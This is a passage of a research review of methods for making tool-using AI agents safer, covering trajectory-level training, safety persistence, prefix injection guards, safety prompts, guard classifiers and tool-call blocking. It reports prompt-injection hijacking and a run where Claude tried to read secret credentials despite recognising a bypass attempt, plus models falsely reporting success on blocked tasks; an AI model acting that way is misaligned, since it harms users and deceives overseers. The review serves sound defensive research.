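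Later methods evaluate an agent's intermediate steps as well as its final decision. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained agents to make a plan, check whether it is safe, and then act or refuse. Their method, MOSAIC, learns from comparisons between pairs of whole trajectories, so it can distinguish an agent that refuses at once from one that refuses only after looking up private data. Across three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, it reduced harmful behaviour by up to half and preserved or improved performance on harmless tasks.

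*Beyond Task Completion* describes two more methods from 2026. FATE turns an agent's own failed attempts into corrected examples, then selects among them based on security, usefulness, over-refusal and trajectory validity. RUBAS separately scores the choice of tool, the details of the call, the written response and its helpfulness. Scoring these separately would catch an agent that refuses in writing while making a harmful call.

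Training data can also cover harm that does not begin with the user's request. The ToolSafety dataset (2025) includes direct requests, indirect harm from outside content and multi-step tasks. *ToolHazard* (2026) argues that such datasets consist mainly of fixed trajectories and give an agent no environment to practise in. It proposes generating interactive environments for reinforcement learning, mainly to counter hijacking, in which hidden instructions in outside content make an agent act against a harmless request.

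*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) rejects refusal training for agents. According to the paper, a model can learn to recognise harm in chat because the harm is in the text, but harm from an agent often depends on whether the user had authorised the action, which the text may not show. A request to delete customer records, for example, could be routine maintenance or sabotage. The paper also reports that refusal training makes agents fail at harmless multi-step tasks while leaving them open to attack. It therefore recommends limiting an agent's permissions from outside the model.

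This argument is strongest for requests that look ordinary and are harmful only because permission is missing. It is weaker for requests whose wording makes the purpose clear, such as those to buy illegal drugs or write malware. The evidence on lost ability is mixed. The BFCL results of Sha and colleagues support the paper's warning, but AgentAlign improved performance on harmless tasks in two of three models. The proportion and variety of harmless tasks in the training data probably matter a great deal.

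### Whether safety training lasts

Developers often keep training a model after making it safer, so safety training is of limited use if the next round of training undoes it. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools, to test whether the effects of safety training last through further training. A judge model scores each trajectory from 0 to 3, separately for safety and helpfulness.

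In one ToolEmu task, a user asks an agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't give the new dose. Qwen2.5-7B guessed 1,500 mg and updated the record, scoring 3 for helpfulness but only 1 for safety. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose and scored 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety. Most ToolEmu tasks are legitimate requests like this one, so a model usually gets a high safety score by acting carefully rather than by refusing.

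All four chat models in Plaut's study began with low safety scores of 1.4 to 1.7, because they tended to act at the first opportunity. Plaut had expected them to start out safe and become less so with helpfulness training but, given the low scores, trained them for safety first, using DPO on pairs of trajectories in which one was much safer than the other. A second round used pairs in which one trajectory was much more helpful.

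Plaut measures how much of the safety gain remains after the second round:

$$\text{Persistence}=\frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}}-S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}}-S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

*S* is the safety score after the training named in the subscript. Suppose a model scores 2.5 after safety training alone, 1.5 after helpfulness training alone, and 2.3 after both in sequence. Persistence is then (2.3 − 1.5) / (2.5 − 1.5) = 0.8, so 80% of the gain remains. A value of 0 would mean that helpfulness training had erased the gain, and a value of 1 would mean that it had no effect on the gain.

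Persistence averaged 84% with both weaker and stronger limits on how far training could change the model. Individual results ranged from 64% in Mistral NeMo to 105% in Qwen, where the excess over 100% could be due to chance. When Plaut reversed the order, almost none of the gain in helpfulness persisted after the later safety training, with an average of 11% under the weaker limit and 4% under the stronger one.

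These numbers are more reliable than those from most of the other experiments. Plaut repeated the training with three random seeds, tested the models on tasks absent from their training, and used a different judge for testing than for choosing the training pairs.

One possible explanation is that DPO keeps a model close to its starting point. The second round started from the safe model, so this limit would have protected its safety. Plaut replies that the first round had the same kind of limit and still changed the models much more. Another explanation is that the helpfulness training was ineffective, which would explain why the models stayed safe through it and why later safety training overrode it. Plaut doubts this explanation but has not ruled it out.

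The result does not contradict the safety losses found by Hahm et al., Yang et al. and Zhan et al., because those studies tested whether agents would comply with harmful requests. An agent could remain careful about drug doses and still become more willing to post abuse. The training also differed. In Plaut's data, helpfulness scores had almost no correlation with safety scores (R² = 0.01), so choosing the more helpful trajectory did not systematically favour the less safe one. Search training, by contrast, rewards following the question closely, which causes harm when the question itself is harmful.

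To find out whether refusals last as well, researchers could train a model on AgentAlign's data, then on harmless web demonstrations, and apply the same persistence measure to its refusal rate. They could run the same test on the models trained with SafeSearch, MOSAIC or the activation penalty.

Plaut also found that, across all the trained models, those that gained more safety usually lost more helpfulness (R² = 0.77 for a linear fit). Training on both goals at once gave a result near the same line, so it did not avoid the tradeoff. However, the combined training had far fewer suitable pairs of trajectories, which may have limited it.

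The trade-off is avoidable. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which supplied some of the training trajectories, scored 2.5 for safety and 2.6 for helpfulness without this training. A model can often do well on both by looking up missing information before it acts, but the smaller models did not learn to do this from the examples.

The apparent conflict with SafeSearch and AgentAlign, which improved safety with little or no loss of performance, may come from how the studies measure usefulness. Those two methods reduce harm on one set of requests and are tested for usefulness on another, so a model can do well by telling the two sets apart. ToolEmu scores safety and usefulness on the same task. Stopping to ask about a dose, for example, makes the agent safer but leaves the user's request unfinished.

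## Safeguards added after training

Developers can also protect an agent without changing its weights. They can begin its responses with a reminder, add safety instructions to its prompt, check requests with a separate model, or block forbidden tool calls. All four have reduced harm in tests, but some studies did little to test whether the agent became worse at ordinary tasks.

### Searching for an opening phrase

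Forcing an agent to begin with "I can't" makes it fail many harmless tasks, so Hahm and colleagues looked for an opening that leaves the decision to the agent. Their method, PING (Prefix Injection Guard), automates the search:

1. GPT-4o writes five candidate phrases.
2. The tuned agent tries a few harmful and harmless tasks with each phrase at the start of its response.
3. Each phrase earns a refusal score, which is the share of harmful tasks refused, and a performance score on the harmless tasks. The sum of the two is its total score.
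4. GPT-4o receives the three best phrases by refusal, by performance and by total score, and uses them as examples for the next five. If no phrase has reached a minimum total, it gets no examples and starts afresh.
5. After 20 rounds, the phrase with the highest total wins.

For web agents, the researchers used seven harmful and seven harmless tasks. They added the fraction of harmful tasks the agent refused to the fraction of harmless tasks it did not refuse, and set the minimum total at 1.5 out of 2. An agent that refuses everything scores 1, and so does an agent that refuses nothing. A phrase that makes the agent refuse six of the seven harmful tasks and none of the harmless ones scores 6/7 + 1 ≈ 1.86.

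The search takes little compute because it found near-optimal phrases within three or four rounds. According to one appendix, the researchers therefore ran only five rounds of ten phrases for code agents, but their table of settings lists 20 rounds of five.

The paper also defines the performance score in two ways, as success on harmless tasks in the main text and as the absence of refusal wording in the instructions to GPT-4o. Under the second definition, a phrase that confused the agent without making it refuse would get a full score. This could have led to a poor choice of phrase, but it doesn't affect the final results, which measure whether agents completed the tasks.

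PING raised refusals of harmful tasks by an average of 68.3 percentage points on web tasks and 44.6 on coding tasks, while success on harmless tasks fell by 1.8 points in both. The phrase selected for the Llama web agent commits it to "consistently refusing any requests that could be harmful or unethical". With this phrase, the share of harmful tasks the agent completed fell from 61.9% to 9.5%.

This agent refused 79.4% of the time when the phrase came before its response, compared with 14.3% when a similar phrase came after the user's prompt. Hahm and colleagues couldn't insert text into the responses of the closed models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, so they added the phrase to the user's prompt instead. GPT-4o-mini then refused 73.0% of risky code tasks, up from 37.0%, and Gemini refused 69.5%, up from 3.2%. Commercial models may follow a reminder in the prompt more reliably than a small Llama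 model does, though the tasks were also different.

PING worked less well for the small code agents. Llama refused only 35.6% of the risky tasks and Qwen 29.9%, perhaps because some of the tasks involve insecure rather than malicious code.

### Safety instructions at run time

Developers can also put safety instructions in the system prompt, and it matters whether fine-tuning included these instructions. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) recommends leaving them out of fine-tuning and adding them only when people use the model, an approach called "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing".

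Llama-2 was trained on school mathematics and then given 400 direct harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that received the most harmful rating.

| Safety prompt in training | Safety prompt in use | Harmful responses | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 11.0% | 33.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.1% | 33.5% |
| Yes | No | 6.8% | 31.6% |
| No | Yes | 1.1% | 30.0% |

Using the safety prompt both during and after tuning was worse than never using it. One plausible reason is that the model learned to answer every question that followed the prompt, since all the training questions were harmless. When the prompt was added only after tuning, it still worked as a warning. Lyu and colleagues say they don't fully understand the mechanism.

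The method lowered Llama-2's maths accuracy by about 3 points. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding the prompt only at run time cut harmful responses from 22.8% to 4.5% and barely changed accuracy.

The safety prompt also cut the tuned Llama-2's compliance with harmful requests disguised as maths problems from 22% to 5%. Adding 2,483 safety examples to the training data instead of using the prompt lowered compliance only to 14%, probably because the examples were short, direct requests that looked nothing like maths problems.

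Lyu and colleagues tested their method on text tasks without tools. When Hahm and colleagues applied it to their agents, it produced fewer refusals than PING in every open model, on both web and code tasks. PING also beat a prompt containing five harmful and five harmless example tasks.

The comparison may somewhat understate how well safety instructions can work. For code agents, the instructions included replacing risky commands with safer ones where possible. An agent that did this would have acted safely without adding to the refusal rate. The web agent's prompt also kept its earlier instruction to try not to reject the user's demands, although the new section instructed the agent to put safety first.

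Safety instructions also helped in three 2026 studies of tool calls, which tested models as released, without further agentic training. In Cartagena and Teixeira's study, the instructions reduced the share of harmful runs in which Claude attempted forbidden calls from 20% to 5%. GPT-5.2's share fell from 69% to 27%, and DeepSeek's fell less, from 79% to 62%.

*Before Retrieval Begins* combines a safety warning with a tool description that discourages unsafe calls. Across six models, the average rate of harmful calls fell from 57.4% to 43.2%. Hermes-3-8B improved by 36 points, but Qwen2.5-7B got slightly worse. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, safety instructions lowered the rate of unsafe calls on requests that the models had refused in chat, from 63% to 39% in Qwen3-14B but only from 25% to 23% in Mistral-7B.

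These figures cover only harmful requests, so they don't measure how much useful work the instructions prevented. Cartagena and Teixeira included legitimate requests but counted only forbidden calls, so a model that declined every legitimate request would have had a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues' trained Qwen agent declined 29% of harmless tasks when given such an instruction.

### Separate guard models

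A guard model is a classifier that labels requests or responses as safe or unsafe. Because it is separate from the agent, training the agent doesn't change it. Hahm and colleagues tested WildGuard and Meta's LlamaGuard3 on their code agents. Both guards received the request at the first step, and WildGuard also received the agent's response. If the guard labelled a task unsafe, the system rejected it.

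The table gives the share of risky code tasks refused. The bottom row is the average success rate on harmless household tasks.

| Tuned code agent | No safeguard | LlamaGuard3 | WildGuard | PING | PING and WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% | 12.2% | 12.2% | 35.6% | 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.1% | 11.1% | 32.6% | 29.9% | 38.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 1.5% | 10.7% | 31.8% | 63.5% | 63.7% |
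| GPT-4o-mini | 37.0% | 38.4% | 53.0% | 73.0% | 75.4% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 3.2% | 11.8% | 26.9% | 69.5% | 80.8% |
| Success on harmless tasks | 76.8% | 73.7% | 76.5% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

PING did better than either guard, WildGuard or LlamaGuard3, in four of the five agents. In Qwen, WildGuard refused slightly more risky tasks than PING and did not reduce success on household tasks. Adding WildGuard to PING raised refusals by another 5.3 points on average, with no further loss of success. LlamaGuard3 stopped the fewest risky tasks and reduced success on harmless ones the most.

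LlamaGuard3 may have done poorly partly because its prompt called for a judgment of the agent's last message but included only the user's. The prompt also listed 13 categories of harm, such as violent crimes and privacy, but none specifically for dangerous code. The household tasks, such as putting a hot apple in a fridge, are an easy test of over-refusal. Legitimate security work would be harder for a guard to distinguish from an attack.

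*Before Retrieval Begins* trained classifiers to flag harmful tool calls before they ran. A classifier trained only on harmful and neutral requests wrongly flagged 91% to 100% of harmless requests about dangerous topics, such as requests for educational material. After retraining with examples of these harmless requests, the classifiers flagged at least 98% of harmful calls and 5% of harmless ones. A classifier that used only the text of the request did about as well as one that used the model's activations.

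Even a 5% false-alarm rate can be a serious problem when harmful requests are rare. If 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful, such a classifier would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 500 harmless ones. The test requests were also synthetic and followed fixed templates, so accuracy on real requests could be lower.

### When the guard is fine-tuned too

Fine-tuning a guard model can undo its safety training. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, trained three guard models on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca. The refusal rate of IBM's Granite Guardian fell from 85% to 0%, and WildGuard's fell from 35% to 5%. LlamaGuard-3's rose from 5% to 15%.

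These rates come from only 20 harmful prompts, and the researchers detected refusals by keywords. Checking for refusals is an odd way to test a classifier, which labels requests rather than declining them. Before further training, 90% of LlamaGuard-3's outputs counted as neither refusal nor compliance, which suggests that the test didn't measure how well the model worked as a guard.

Granite Guardian may have stopped working entirely, rather than losing only its ability to recognize harm. After training, all its outputs were ambiguous, and the measured distance between its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts was exactly zero. Testing it on other tasks would help settle this.

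In a larger test across four sets of harmful requests, WildGuard's attack success rate rose less, from 9.2% to 17.1%. LlamaGuard-3 judged the results, so this test also seems to measure what WildGuard wrote rather than how many harmful requests it would have let through.

Hossain and colleagues also tried a remedy that penalises changes along the activation directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts. It brought Granite Guardian's refusal rate back to 75% and lowered WildGuard's attack success rate to 3.6%. A simpler precaution is to leave the guard's weights unchanged when tuning the agent. Developers who need to adapt a guard should retest its labels afterward on both harmful and harmless requests.

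### Blocking forbidden calls

Software can also check each tool call against fixed rules before running it. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, the rules specified who could use which tool and with what arguments. When a model attempted a forbidden call, the software blocked it and returned a denial. It also removed personal information from the results of permitted calls.

The researchers counted a leak when a model attempted a forbidden call and personal information appeared in its final message. With neutral instructions, the rules reduced leaks in all six models, from 6 points in Claude to 31 in GLM. The largest reduction was 34 points when the system prompt encouraged tool use, the condition in which most models behaved worst.

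The rules did not detectably reduce attempts. The largest difference was 4.5 points, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 10 to 13 points. The design also made a reduction unlikely, because the models learned about the rules only when the software denied a call, and by then the run already counted as containing a forbidden attempt. The result doesn't show whether a denial discourages further attempts, or whether telling models about the rules in advance would help.

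Blocking still matters because it can prevent harm whatever the model tries to do. The continued attempts matter too, because any forbidden call that the rules miss will run. If a model attempts forbidden calls in a share *a* of harmful runs and the rules stop a share *c* of those attempts, the share of runs in which a forbidden call succeeds is

$$a(1-c)$$

If the rules stopped 95% of attempts, GPT-5.2's attempt rate of 69% would lead to a successful forbidden call in about 3.5% of harmful runs. Adding the safety instructions, which lowered its attempt rate to 27%, would reduce that to about 1.4%. This assumes one attempt per run and that the rules work equally well in both cases, but it shows why developers benefit from combining the two safeguards.

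A model may also become less careful if it expects other software to stop it. In one run, Claude identified a request as an attempt to get around its safety training but still tried to read four secret credentials, reasoning that it would "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". The rules blocked the calls, which would otherwise have succeeded.

The rules flagged calls in 3.8% of legitimate runs, and DeepSeek accounted for 92 of the 147 cases. Some of these calls deserved blocking, such as one in which DeepSeek had to check a single setting but also requested the whole configuration file. Cartagena and Teixeira noticed that some models tried other tools after a denial, or reported success on a task that the rules had blocked. They did not measure how often either happened, or how often blocking kept a model from finishing a legitimate task.

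### Comparing the safeguards

Most of these tests used tasks whose harm was visible in the request or in a single call. The harmful web tasks for PING needed at most four steps, and the guards checked only the first step. Cartagena and Teixeira allowed up to ten turns but applied their rules to each call separately. An agent could retrieve a list of patients and then a list of medications, both with permission, and combine them to reveal something private. Cartagena and Teixeira cite an earlier study in which attacks built from individually harmless calls succeeded more than 90% of the time.

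| Safeguard | Access needed | Measured benefit | Measured cost | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PING | Start of the agent's response, or the user's prompt in closed models | Refusals up 68.3 points on web tasks and 44.6 on code | 1.8 points of success on harmless tasks | Disguised requests; harm that emerges only over several steps |
| Run-time safety instructions | System prompt | Runs with forbidden attempts down 15 to 42 points in six models | About 3 points of maths accuracy in Llama-2; unknown for the agents in the 2026 studies | Success on harmless agent tasks; harm spread across several calls |
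| LlamaGuard3 | Requests | Refusals of risky code tasks up 7 points on average | 3 points of success on household tasks | Legitimate security work; anything after the first step |
| WildGuard | Requests and responses | Refusals of risky code tasks up 22 points on average | 0.3 points of success on household tasks | Legitimate security work; anything after the first step |
| Classifier for tool calls | Text of the request | At least 98% of harmful calls caught | 5% of harmless calls flagged | Real requests; sequences of calls |
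| Blocking rules | Software that runs the tools | Leaks down 6 to 31 points with neutral instructions | Rules triggered in 3.8% of legitimate runs | Completion of legitimate tasks; calls that are harmful only in combination |
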